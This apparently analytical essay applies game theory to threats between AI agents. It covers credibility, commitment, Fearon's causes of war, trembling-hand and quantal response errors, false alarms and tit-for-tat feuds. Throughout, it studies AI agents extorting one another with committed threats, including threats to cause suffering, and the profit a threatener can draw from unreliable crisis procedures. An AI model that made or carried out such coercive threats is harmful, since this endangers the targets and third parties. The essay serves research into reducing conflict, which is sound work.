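# Conflict from errors, noise and misperception among threat-making AI agents

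## Why ideal agents would settle, and how errors prevent it

A threat is a statement or standing policy of harming someone unless they meet a demand. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, took a strong interest in threats during the Cold War because nuclear deterrence depends on one. AI safety researchers later began to ask what happens when AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals on their own, bargain with one another and can do each other serious damage.

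In theory, two agents that understand each other perfectly and always do what they have decided to do should be able to settle a dispute without either carrying out a costly threat. But this result depends heavily on the agents making no errors, and real agents misread signals, malfunction and hold false beliefs about each other.

### Threats, credibility and commitment

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a threatener as announcing that it will respond to a refusal with an act it would plainly rather not perform once the refusal has happened. He used "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser to leave or face the police is giving a warning, while one who says "leave or I shoot" is usually making a threat.

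Threats also differ from ordinary hard bargaining. A buyer who says "that is my last offer" threatens only to walk away, which leaves the seller where they started. The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes extortion from such bargaining because a victim who resists extortion ends up worse off than in the default case, and the extorter has made the threat only to force a surrender.

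Carrying out the threat would harm the threatener and bring it no benefit, so the target (the agent under threat) has good reason to doubt it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, called this a "built-in implausibility". A threat's credibility is how strongly the target believes that the harm would follow a refusal. Ellsberg lists four ways to raise it: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Binding oneself is the plainest form of commitment, an arrangement that restricts an agent's later actions so that others can rely on them.

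People who work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) pay particular attention to threats. A threatener chooses a harm for how much the target wants to avoid it, whereas in most conflicts the damage is a by-product of fighting over something else. If the target cares above all about preventing suffering, the obvious threat is to cause a great deal of it. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay from this community, examines when extortion is feasible and how to make it less attractive. The concern is with threats that are carried out, since a threat that succeeds transfers resources without causing the threatened suffering.

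### A worked example

Suppose one AI agent demands d = 30 units of a resource from another and threatens to do harm that the target values at H = 100 if it refuses. The threatener would lose c = 10 by carrying out the threat. Both agents know all three numbers, and neither makes mistakes.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | +30 | −30 |
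| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries it out | −10 | −100 |

After a refusal, the threatener can carry out the threat and lose 10, or do nothing and lose nothing. If it is free to choose, it does nothing. The target foresees this and refuses, so the threat is not worth making.

If the threatener commits to its threat, for example with a program that automatically does the damage after any refusal, and the target can inspect that program, the target must choose between losing 30 and losing 100, so it pays. If the target instead visibly commits first to refusing all demands, a threatener that can see this expects only a loss of 10 from making a threat, so it doesn't make one. Who ends up with the 30 depends heavily on who can commit, and when. The harm of 100 does not occur in any of these cases.

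If the target gives a probability q to the harm following a refusal, refusing costs it 100q on average. If it expects no harm after paying, it pays whenever q is above 0.3. But a threat loses its force if the target expects the harm whatever it does. *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson, 2018) states that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. If r is the probability that the harm arrives even though the target has paid, the target pays only if q − r is above 0.3. For a committed threatener that never errs, q is 1 and r is 0, so q − r has its maximum value of 1.

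In this error-free world, the size of the threatened harm hardly matters. If c rises from 10 to 1,000, the committed threatener still collects its 30, because it never has to carry out the threat. Schelling's example is a dispute over the last slice of toast. A diner who threatens suicide at the table will get the toast as surely as one who threatens to throw scrambled eggs, provided the other diner knows that the threatener has no choice but to follow through. As far as deterrence goes, Schelling argues, no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe, since a successful threat is never carried out: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." This reasoning is sound for agents that never err, but dangerous for agents that might carry out a threat by accident.

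### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

If agents can foresee the losses from conflict, why do they ever fight? The political scientist James Fearon framed this question for war, and most later work has kept his framing. Fighting destroys things, so both sides could have done better by agreeing to the same final division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that to explain war between rational states, one has to show what stopped them from finding such an agreement beforehand, not just that war looked attractive to somebody.

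In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In whole dollars, these splits run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. They make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to conflict. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, side A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then A's share can lie anywhere between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

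The threat example has the same structure. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener at −10 and the target at −100. To avoid that outcome, the target would give up anything below 100 and the threatener anything below 10. The range of settlements both prefer is therefore 110 wide, again the sum of the two losses, and it includes walking away.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this: that there is one true probability of victory and both sides know it, that neither side is fond of gambling, and that the prize can be divided finely enough. He then relaxes them and asks what else could block a deal, which leads him to three explanations for war.

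One obstacle to settlement is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. If each player in the $100 game is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Talking may not correct their estimates, because a state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight, so the other side discounts what it hears. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The statement had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Japan's leaders, by contrast, had reason to withhold information before their war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, but Japan could not explain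 why without giving away its plan of attack.

Another is that the two sides cannot commit to a deal they both want. If whoever attacks first in the $100 game wins three times in four, a surprise attack is worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55 to either player, and no split gives both $55. Peace would still be better for both than the war they get, but neither can trust the other to keep it. A shift in power can cause the same problem over a longer period. A declining state may attack now because its rival cannot commit to keeping its demands modest after growing stronger.

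Fearon finds the third explanation, a prize that nobody can divide, logically possible but mostly unconvincing, because states can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues, or draw lots.

### From states to AI agents

The model applies to machines as well as states, because nothing in it depends on the players being human. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies it to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Goldstein argues that such a conflict would involve many of the conditions Fearon identified. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the sides may disagree about who would win. Those capabilities may also grow in sudden jumps, which would make any bargain unstable.

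The more general treatment, and the one closest to threats between AI agents, comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks when artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broadly human-level abilities or better) would fight at a cost to themselves. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer the same alternative. Clifton keeps Fearon's private information and inability to commit as causes but drops indivisibility from the main list, arguing that rational agents who fight over something indivisible are not being inefficient by their own standards.

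Clifton also adds miscoordination. Fearon assumes that if a peaceful equilibrium exists (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), the players will reach one, but Clifton does not. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If both think the other is likely enough to swerve, each does best by driving straight on, and they crash. Two agents are in much the same position when they commit to incompatible demands, each unsure what the other will commit to. Clifton's last category is conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, which shrink the bargaining range because an agent that enjoys its opponent's losses minds the fight less.

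Clifton calls this taxonomy exhaustive apart from a few implausible edge cases. That may well be right for the agents it covers, which are expected utility maximisers: they weigh each possible outcome by how likely they think it is and take the action with the best average. But the taxonomy does not cover an agent that works out the best action and then performs a different one. It only partly covers other mistakes. An agent can maximise expected utility on the basis of a false sensor reading or a poor guess about its opponent, and some of the resulting conflicts would count as miscoordination. The taxonomy does not address how often such readings and guesses are wrong, or how much damage the errors cause.

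Both earlier papers largely set errors aside. Goldstein assumes that the parties mostly act rationally, and mentions only in passing that faster decisions bring more errors. Fearon excludes disagreements that arise because analysts cope differently with a complex world, since these come from bounded rationality (the limits on what a reasoner can work out). Yet Fearon concedes in the conclusion that bounded rationality may explain more disagreements about relative power than private information does. Rational leaders who met a stubborn opponent should have lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning, but Fearon knew of no clear case in any international crisis where leaders had done so. This is a good reason to treat error as a subject of its own.

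### Errors and losing gambles

A threat can end badly even when nobody has made an error. Suppose a threatener that has bound itself to its threats deals with many targets. Four in five would lose 100 if it carried out the threat. The fifth keeps backups, would lose only 20, and would rather take that loss than pay 30. The threatener knows these proportions but cannot tell which targets have backups, since any target can claim to have them. A demand of 30 brings in 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 per target on average, where 10 is the threatener's own loss from carrying out a threat. A demand of 19, which every target would pay, brings in 19. So the threatener demands 30, and one time in five it does damage that leaves both sides worse off than the smaller demand would have. Fearon derived the same trade-off for war. Under broad conditions, the best demand for a state unsure of its opponent carries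 some risk of a fight.

If the threatener is wrong about the proportions and only one target in ten would pay 30, its average result is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 10 = −6. It would not have made the threat if it had known the true proportions. A single refusal looks the same in both cases, but the gambler would make the same threat again even if told the true odds. An error is a fault in what the agent observed, what it believed about the other agent, or what it did.

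Gambles and errors can overlap. An agent that relies on a sensor it knows is wrong one time in a hundred is taking a gamble, and a false reading is still an error. The distinction matters mostly for remedies. If agents could prove their private information to each other, the gamble over backups would disappear, since the threatener could ask each target for what that target would pay, but such proof would not stop a program from firing when it should not.

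Four failures can prevent the peaceful result in the worked example. In an execution error, which game theorists call a tremble, an agent does something other than what it chose, such as harming a target that has paid. In a perception error, an agent wrongly observes what another agent did or signalled. It may see a violation that never happened (a false alarm) or fail to see a real one (a miss). An irrevocable commitment is one that an agent cannot withdraw, even after learning that it rests on an error. A modelling error is a wrong belief about the other agent's aims, options, information or way of deciding. Unlike the other three failures, an irrevocable commitment can be a deliberate choice made for good reasons, but it removes the chance to correct the others. A threatener that misreads a payment as a refusal can still check and call off the punishment, unless it has given up the power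 to do so.

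## Threats carried out by mistake

Game theorists have studied execution errors, or slips, since the 1970s, but mostly to work out which threats a rational opponent should believe. They have paid less attention to the damage slips cause.

### The trembling hand

A town's only shop might threaten a ruinous price war if a rival opens there. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the payoffs that the economist Reinhard Selten used for this entry game.

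| What happens | Rival | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The rival opens and the shop shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The rival opens and the shop starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In one equilibrium, the rival opens and the shop shares the market. In another, the rival stays out because the shop plans to fight. Fighting would cost the shop 2, so the plan looks irrational, but it costs nothing as long as the rival stays out.

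Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, ruled out equilibria of this kind by assuming that every player occasionally makes mistakes. If the rival means to stay out but opens by mistake with probability ε, a shop that plans to fight gets 5(1 − ε) on average, while a shop that plans to share gets 5(1 − ε) + 2ε. Sharing is better however small ε is, so the assumption rules out the threat to fight. It also rules out the threat in the earlier worked example if the threatener has not committed itself. If the target refuses by mistake with probability ε, planning to do harm gives the threatener 10ε less on average than planning to do nothing.

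Van Damme (2002) sets out the general construction in *Strategic Equilibrium*. Whenever a player has to choose, they suffer "momentary insanity" with some small probability ε. An unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action, and gives every available action a positive probability. If the player intends to take an action with probability s, and the mechanism would pick it with probability m, the player takes it with probability (1 − ε)s + εm. Slips at different points are independent. In an equilibrium of this perturbed game, each player's intentions are the best available given how often everyone slips.

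A set of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the error rates shrink to zero, for at least one way of shrinking them. Every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one such equilibrium.

Selten's older test, subgame perfection, already rules out the price war. It requires a plan to be in equilibrium in every part of the game that forms a game of its own. There may be no such part when a player has to move without knowing what the other has done. The trembling-hand test covers these cases as well, because slips give every possible situation some chance of arising. One need not take the slips literally. Dilmé (2025) shows in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* that, for typical payoffs, a version of the trembling-hand test picks out the same equilibria as a test with slightly altered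 payoffs and a small chance of meeting a player whose behaviour is fixed in advance.

Assuming that the probability of error shrinks to zero works for deciding whether a threat is believable. It is a poor guide to how much damage the threat will do, because in the limit even an enormous harm is multiplied by a probability of zero. A threatener whose program automatically punishes any refusal passes Selten's test, since it has no choice left to make after a refusal. In the limit, the target pays and nobody is hurt. But if the program misfires on 1% of the targets that pay, those targets are hurt anyway.

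Rosenthal had a similar complaint about theories that rely completely on other people's rationality. In one example, you can take x dollars or leave the decision to a stranger, who then chooses between nothing for either of you and $1 for the stranger with $1 million for you. If the stranger is certain to take the dollar, you should turn down even $999,999. Rosenthal told people that the stranger was very sensible but would stay anonymous, and asked what value of x would make them indifferent. The answer was always less than a million. This seems right, because if the stranger mistakenly chooses nothing one time in a hundred, leaving the decision to them is worth $990,000 on average.

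Errors can also change which threats work if their probability stays above zero. In Selten's full version of the entry game, a chain store faces a different potential rival in each of 20 towns, one after another. The store has no reason to fight in the last town, since it has no later rivals to frighten. It then has no reason to fight in the town before, and so on back to the first, so all 20 rivals should enter. Selten called this a paradox because it is hard to believe a real chain store would behave this way. Rosenthal argued that if each player expects others to err, and to err more often when little is at stake, small doubts about the last town can compound as the players reason backwards. The threat might then deter most of the early rivals.

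### When a target complies

As before, q is the chance that the harm follows a refusal. We replace r, the chance of harm after payment from any cause, with e, the chance that the threatener's own mistake, such as a software fault or a false alarm, causes the harm after payment.

A target that pays loses the demand d for certain, and also loses H with probability e. A target that refuses loses H with probability q. Paying is better when d + eH is less than qH, or

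(q − e)H > d.

This is the compliance condition. With the earlier numbers (d = 30, H = 100, q = 1) and e at 1%, the left side is 99, far above the 30 needed for the target to comply. The target would keep complying until e reached 70%. Accidents have to be extremely common before they make a threat of this size fail, so they are unlikely to drive out accident-prone threateners.

The 1% error rate applies to each threat, so the risk grows with the number of threats. If a threatener makes 100 threats and every target obeys, the chance of carrying out at least one by mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the accidents are independent. If all 100 threats ran on copies of one program, a single fault could set off many of them together. The average number of accidents would still be one, but there might be a 1% chance of 100 accidents at once and a 99% chance of none. The risk from a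 standing threat also builds up over time. A deterrent with a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year has about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years.

### Why threats may be larger than they need to be

Without errors, making a threat larger than necessary neither helps nor hurts. The table shows the results at an error rate of 1%, assuming that carrying out the threat always costs the threatener c = 10.

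| Threatened harm H | Target's expected accident loss, eH | Threatener's expected accident loss, ec | Highest e at which the target still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 99.7% |

A threat of 31 would be enough to collect the 30. Raising the threat from 100 to 10,000 gains the threatener nothing in this example, but it increases the target's expected accident loss from 1 to 100, more than three times what the target hands over. The target still pays because refusing would cost it 10,000.

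One reason to threaten 10,000 is doubt about the target. The threatener may not know how much the target minds the harm, or how far it believes the threat. If the target puts q at only 10%, H has to exceed 30/0.09, or about 333. A threatener that is unsure of these numbers can threaten more to be safe. Big threats are also sometimes cheaper. Schelling points out that someone who would be content to threaten with tear gas may find that grenades cost less.

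The main problem, though, is that the threatener has little incentive to reduce errors. When H is 10,000, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would save the target 90 on average but the threatener only 0.09, so a purely self-interested threatener would not spend even 0.10 to do it. Larger threats make this worse because targets will keep paying even when the threats are less accurate, as the last column of the table shows.

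All of this assumes that c stays fixed as H grows, which might be true if the same few commands can erase one database or a thousand. If c instead rises in proportion to H, carrying out a threat of 10,000 loses the threatener 1,000, and its expected loss from accidents rises from 0.1 to 10. It then keeps 20 of its 30 and would do better with a smaller threat.

Schelling worked out how such a threatener should behave if the chance of an accident, e, is proportional to the chance of deliberate punishment, q, so that e = aq. For example, a watchdog that is keener to bite trespassers will also bite more innocent callers. The threatener can use a lottery to decide whether to punish defiance, and set q just high enough to secure compliance. If a is 1% and the harm, H, is 10,000, q need only be about 0.3%. The target's expected accident loss then falls from 100 to about 0.3. It stays at about 0.3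 whatever the size of the harm, because the threatener lowers q as H rises.

This is a neat solution, but it works only if the threatener wants to use it. When c is 10, the threatener saves less than 0.1 per threat by using the lottery, and it must also convince the target that the odds are genuine. In most of Schelling's own examples, the threatener would be hurt too, as when a driver speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away the gun. The lottery also doesn't prevent accidents that bypass it, such as a fault that sets off the weapon directly.

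### When the target slips

A threat can also be carried out by mistake when the target tries to comply and fails, perhaps because a payment doesn't go through or a subordinate breaks the rule without permission. A committed threatener then carries out its threat as designed. Schelling lists several ways a sound threat can fail like this, including when the target never properly received it or has some hidden disability that makes compliance impossible.

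Suppose a target that intends to comply fails with probability v, and does not pay when it fails. It then suffers the harm with probability (1 − v)e + vq, where e is the probability of harm if it complies and q is the probability of harm if it fails. With v at 2%, e at 1% and q at 1, the total is 2.98%, and most of that risk comes from the target's own mistakes. If the threatened harm is 10,000, the target's expected loss from accidents is 298.

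The value of v does not affect whether the target tries to comply. Trying to comply rather than refusing reduces the target's expected harm by (1 − v)(q − e)H and costs it (1 − v)d. The factor (1 − v) cancels, leaving the same compliance condition as before, although a clumsier target is harmed more often.

The remedy depends on who slips. Better engineering on the threatener's side lowers e but not v. Making punishment more certain, the usual advice for making a threat credible, makes the target's slips more dangerous. If carrying out the threat also hurts the threatener, it has some reason to care about this danger. With c at 1,000 and v at 2%, and ignoring the threatener's own slips, certain punishment earns it 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 9.4 on average. If H is 100, a 31% chance of punishment is still enough to make the target pay, and it earns the threatener an average of 23.2.

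### Are costly mistakes rarer?

Agents presumably take more care when more is at stake, which ought to make the worst accidents rare. Selten's model of slips leaves out this effect, but some later models include it.

The best known is quantal response equilibrium, which comes from McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Players choose with some randomness, favour options with higher expected payoffs, and assume that everyone else does the same. In equilibrium these assumptions are consistent: if each player responds in this noisy way to the others' probabilities, the same probabilities come out again. In the most common version, the logit, a player takes action a with probability

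P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the player's own expected payoff from a, the sum runs over all the available actions b, and λ measures how precise the player is. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random. As λ grows, play approaches an ordinary equilibrium without errors. Threats unfold in sequence, and *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the idea to such games by applying it at each decision point separately.

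Once the target has paid, doing nothing is worth 0 to the threatener and doing the harm is worth −c, so its chance of doing the harm by mistake is e = 1/(1 + exp(λc)). If λ is about 0.46, e is 1% when c is 10, about 0.01% when c is 20, and about 39% when c is 1. Changing H from 100 to 10,000 does not change e, because H does not appear in the formula.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, proposed in 1978, adds a similar idea to Selten's test. If one action would leave a player worse off than another, the player takes the worse action at most ε times as often as the better one, and ε again shrinks to zero. Van Damme explains this by saying that players work harder to prevent the mistakes that hurt them more. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that the definition doesn't justify this idea. Even if one accepts it, "worse off" refers only to the player who makes the mistake. A threatener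 might accidentally delete one of the target's files, which would lower its own payoff by 10, or delete everything, which would lower its payoff by only 9 because that takes less work. In a proper equilibrium, deleting everything is by far the more likely mistake.

So neither model resolves the worry about harm to someone else. A slip by Rosenthal's stranger costs the stranger $1 and the other person $1 million, but in both models only the $1 affects how often slips happen. The models are more reassuring if the threatener would suffer too, as in a nuclear war, or if it expects retaliation or cares about the target. Reputation is only a limited safeguard. A threatener known for punishing targets that pay weakens its own future threats, since a higher e lowers q − e, but those threats will still work if H is large enough.

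McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their quantal response model to data from a range of experiments, and later researchers have often found that such models fit well. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the general version can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game where players choose simultaneously. So a good fit is weak evidence that costly errors are rare, unless the researcher has fixed the form of the errors in advance, as in the logit version.

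Some accidents are not choices. A worn relay, for example, fails at the same rate whatever it is connected to. Only the people or agents who install it can adjust their precautions to the stakes, and they may well consider only what they themselves stand to lose.

### Risk on purpose

Schelling also described threats that work through the danger of losing control. If I say that I will tip our boat over and drown us both unless you row, you won't believe me, but you might row if I start rocking the boat. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener doesn't have to prove that it would choose disaster, because the final outcome is partly outside its control. He described brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war" that one does not completely control.

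In the compliance condition, deliberate risk counts toward q and accidents count toward e. If I rock the boat to make you row, the rocking puts pressure on you only because I will stop when you do. If the boat were just as likely to capsize either way, you would have no reason to row.

This also shows when a tendency to make mistakes can work as a threat. In the logit example, a threatener that has not committed itself does the harm by mistake 1% of the time whether or not the target pays, since doing it lowers the threatener's payoff by 10 in both cases. So q − e is zero and the target has no reason to pay. But Schelling thought that accidents become more likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and people are rushed. If a refusal starts a crisis and raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, (q − e)H is 0.04H, and the target should pay 30 if H is above 750. This holds even if no one has committed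 to the harm or wants it. The threatener may therefore profit from leaving its crisis procedures unreliable.

Schelling's purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on the wrong number. Its owner shows the adversary that nothing can stop the box until the adversary meets the demand. Such a threat can be too big to serve its purpose, because the danger begins before the adversary has had time to comply. If compliance takes four weeks, the total risk of war is about 4% when the weekly risk is 1%, and about 59% when the weekly risk is 20%.

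Leaving war to chance can also limit the harm from a misjudgment. If the adversary turns out to be unable to stop, a threatener that has promised certain war must fight or lose its credibility, while one that has created a one-in-twenty risk of war will probably avoid both.

However, the odds have to be real, and the adversary has to believe them. Schelling notes that one cannot just announce that the risk has gone up. The appendix to Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) makes a similar objection to Powell's earlier model, in which a defender can openly set the level of nuclear risk. The objection is that a defender could claim to have a dangerous system when it has none.

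In Schram's model, the cumulative risk of a nuclear accident grows the longer a conventional war lasts. Accidents occur at a constant rate n, and the war ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning. Evenly matched sides therefore fight for longer. With α = 0.1 and n = 0.04, an even war ends in a nuclear exchange about 9% of the time, compared with about 3.5% for a war that the defender is 90% likely to win.

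A higher accident rate has mixed effects on deterrence in this model. It helps by making war less attractive to the challenger, but it also makes war less attractive to the defender, who may then need larger conventional forces before resisting is worthwhile. It also rewards finishing quickly, which Schram suggests may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively instead of showing restraint. Speed reduces the danger here only because the accident rate, n, stays the same however fast the two sides act. Schram leaves to future research the case in which rapid decisions make escalation more likely.

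## Misread signals and cycles of retaliation

A threatener has to determine whether a violation has occurred before it can punish one. It can get this wrong even if its program works as its designers intended. It may harm a target that obeyed (a false alarm) or fail to notice a refusal (a miss). If the two agents interact repeatedly, one misreading can also start a cycle of retaliation in which each believes it is responding to the other.

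### Where to set the alarm

Suppose a committed threatener does the threatened harm whenever its sensor reports a violation, and otherwise does nothing. Let a be the false-alarm rate (the chance of a report when the target has complied) and b the miss rate (the chance of no report when the target has refused). The harm then follows a refusal with probability 1 − b and compliance with probability a. With these values for q and e, the compliance condition from the previous section becomes

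(1 − a − b)H > d.

The target's decision depends only on the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. If H is 100 and d is 30, the target complies as long as the two rates add up to less than 70%. But a target that complies loses 100 from a false alarm and nothing from a miss.

Designers can usually trade one error for the other. Most sensors give a reading on a scale, and designers have to decide how high a reading must be to count as a violation. Suppose readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 when the target has complied and on 2 when it has refused, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

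| Alarm threshold | False alarms, a | Misses, b | 1 − a − b | Obedient target's expected loss, aH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.48 | 50 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.48 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 0.16 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 1 gives the strongest deterrent, but with it the threatener punishes about one obedient target in six. Raising the threshold to 2.5 reduces that to about one in 160, and the deterrent is still barely enough to make the target comply (30.2 against a demand of 30). So a threatener that only wants compliance should let many defiant targets go unpunished. In practice it will probably set the threshold well below 2.5, because it doesn't know exactly how much the target fears the harm and because, as with execution errors, the target suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

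A larger threat allows a stricter threshold. If H is 10,000, a threshold of 4.7 is enough, and false alarms fall to about one in a million. The obedient target's expected loss is about 0.01, lower than for any threshold in the table. This assumes that very high readings almost always come from real violations. If the sensor also breaks and gives an extreme reading once in every 10,000 threats, the expected loss goes back up to about 1, and raising the threshold further won't lower it.

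### Why most alarms may be false

The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when nothing has happened. A threatener deciding whether to retaliate needs to know the chance that nothing has happened, given that the alarm has gone off. When violations are rare, this chance can be much higher than the false-alarm rate.

Suppose attacks occur in 1 of every 10,000 periods, and a sensor detects 99% of them but gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. A million periods will contain about 100 attacks, of which the sensor will detect 99. The other 999,900 periods will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of all alarms (99 of 1,099) will be real. A threatener that retaliated after every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, even with a sensor this accurate. Stanislav Petrov made a rough version of this calculation in 1983, when he doubted an alarm because an attack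 seemed unlikely.

Successful deterrence makes alarms less trustworthy. If the threat reduces attacks to 1 in 100,000 periods, only about 1% of alarms are real.

The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor, but it is hard to make the two sensors' errors independent. If they are independent and both sensors have the same error rates, an alarm from both is real about 99% of the time. That falls to about half if one in ten of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that affects both, such as unusual weather or a shared software library.

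A threatener that understands all this may decide to ignore most alarms. Its rivals may then realise that they can attack without retaliation.

### How one error becomes a feud

Game theorists usually study repeated retaliation with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round, so cooperation depends on what each player expects the other to do later.

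Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, which amounts to a standing threat to answer each defection with one defection. Two tit-for-tat players that never make mistakes cooperate forever. Here is what happens if player A defects once by accident.

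| Round | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates, copying round 2 | defects, copying round 2 |
| 4 | defects, copying round 3 | cooperates, copying round 3 |
| 5 | cooperates, copying round 4 | defects, copying round 4 |

The players take turns punishing each other until there is another error, and their average payoff drops from 3 to 2.5. Another error can end the retaliation or make it worse. If A cooperates by accident in round 4, both players cooperate from then on. If B defects by accident in that round, both defect and get 1 each until the next error. A perception error has the same effect as an execution error here, because a tit-for-tat player responds only to the last move it saw.

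If errors keep happening at any steady rate, however low, cooperation eventually falls to half of all moves. Each move is a copy of the other player's previous move, and with probability ε an error turns the copy into its opposite. Since the previous move was also a copy, one can trace any move back, round by round, to the cooperation at the start. The move will be cooperative if the number of errors along the way is even. After t copies, the chance of this is

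½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t,

which approaches one half as t grows. With a 1% error rate, the players cooperate about 91% of the time after 10 copies and 57% after 100. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the time this takes, but the end point stays the same. In the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common, and the average payoff is 2.25, exactly what the players would get by tossing coins. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, reports the same fall from 100% cooperation to 50% under slight noise.

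### Forgiveness and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat is a simple repair. It always cooperates after cooperation, but it also cooperates after a defection with some probability g. Call the four payoffs T = 5 (for defecting alone), R = 3 (for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (for mutual defection) and S = 0 (for cooperating alone). If errors are rare, the most a player can forgive without inviting exploitation is

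g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term covers an opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperating. It gains T − R when it defects, then loses R − S in the next round with probability 1 − g. With these payoffs, the defection loses more than it gains on average if g is below 1/3. The second term covers an opponent that always defects. It averages P + g(T − P), which is less than R if g is below 1/2. The lower limit applies, so the player should forgive about one defection in three.

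With this generosity, an error leads to two retaliations on average, since each defection has a two-in-three chance of provoking another. If 1% of moves go wrong, two generous players cooperate about 97% of the time in the long run, compared with 50% for two ordinary tit-for-tat players. The drawback is that a constant defector scores about 2.3 per round against a generous player, but only about 1 against an ordinary tit-for-tat player.

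Contrite tit-for-tat follows a rule from the anthropologist Robert Boyd, which Timmermans describes in terms of "good standing". A player loses its good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only when the player is in good standing and its opponent is not. If A defects by accident, A loses its standing. In the next round B punishes A, while A cooperates and accepts the punishment. A is then back in good standing and B never lost it, so both cooperate from then on. An opponent can't exploit this leniency, because A forgives B only for punishing A's own mistake.

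However, contrition works only if the players agree about what happened. Suppose A cooperates but B mistakenly sees a defection. B defects in the next round and believes this is justified. A knows it cooperated, so it sees B's defection as unprovoked and defects in the round after that. By then B thinks the matter is settled and has gone back to cooperating, so it sees A's defection as a new offence. The two alternate as ordinary tit-for-tat players do, and each has done nothing wrong according to its own record. Contrite tit-for-tat repairs execution errors but not perception errors, while generosity works on both.

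*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generous and contrite tit-for-tat using tournaments, simulations in which successful strategies spread, and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did better still, restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Wu and Axelrod also tested Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, and found that it was not robust. Two Pavlov players recover from an accidental defection after one round of mutual defection, but Pavlov cooperates every other round with an opponent that always defects. The noise in these tests consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, the kind that suits contrition best. The ranking might well differ if the players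 misread each other.

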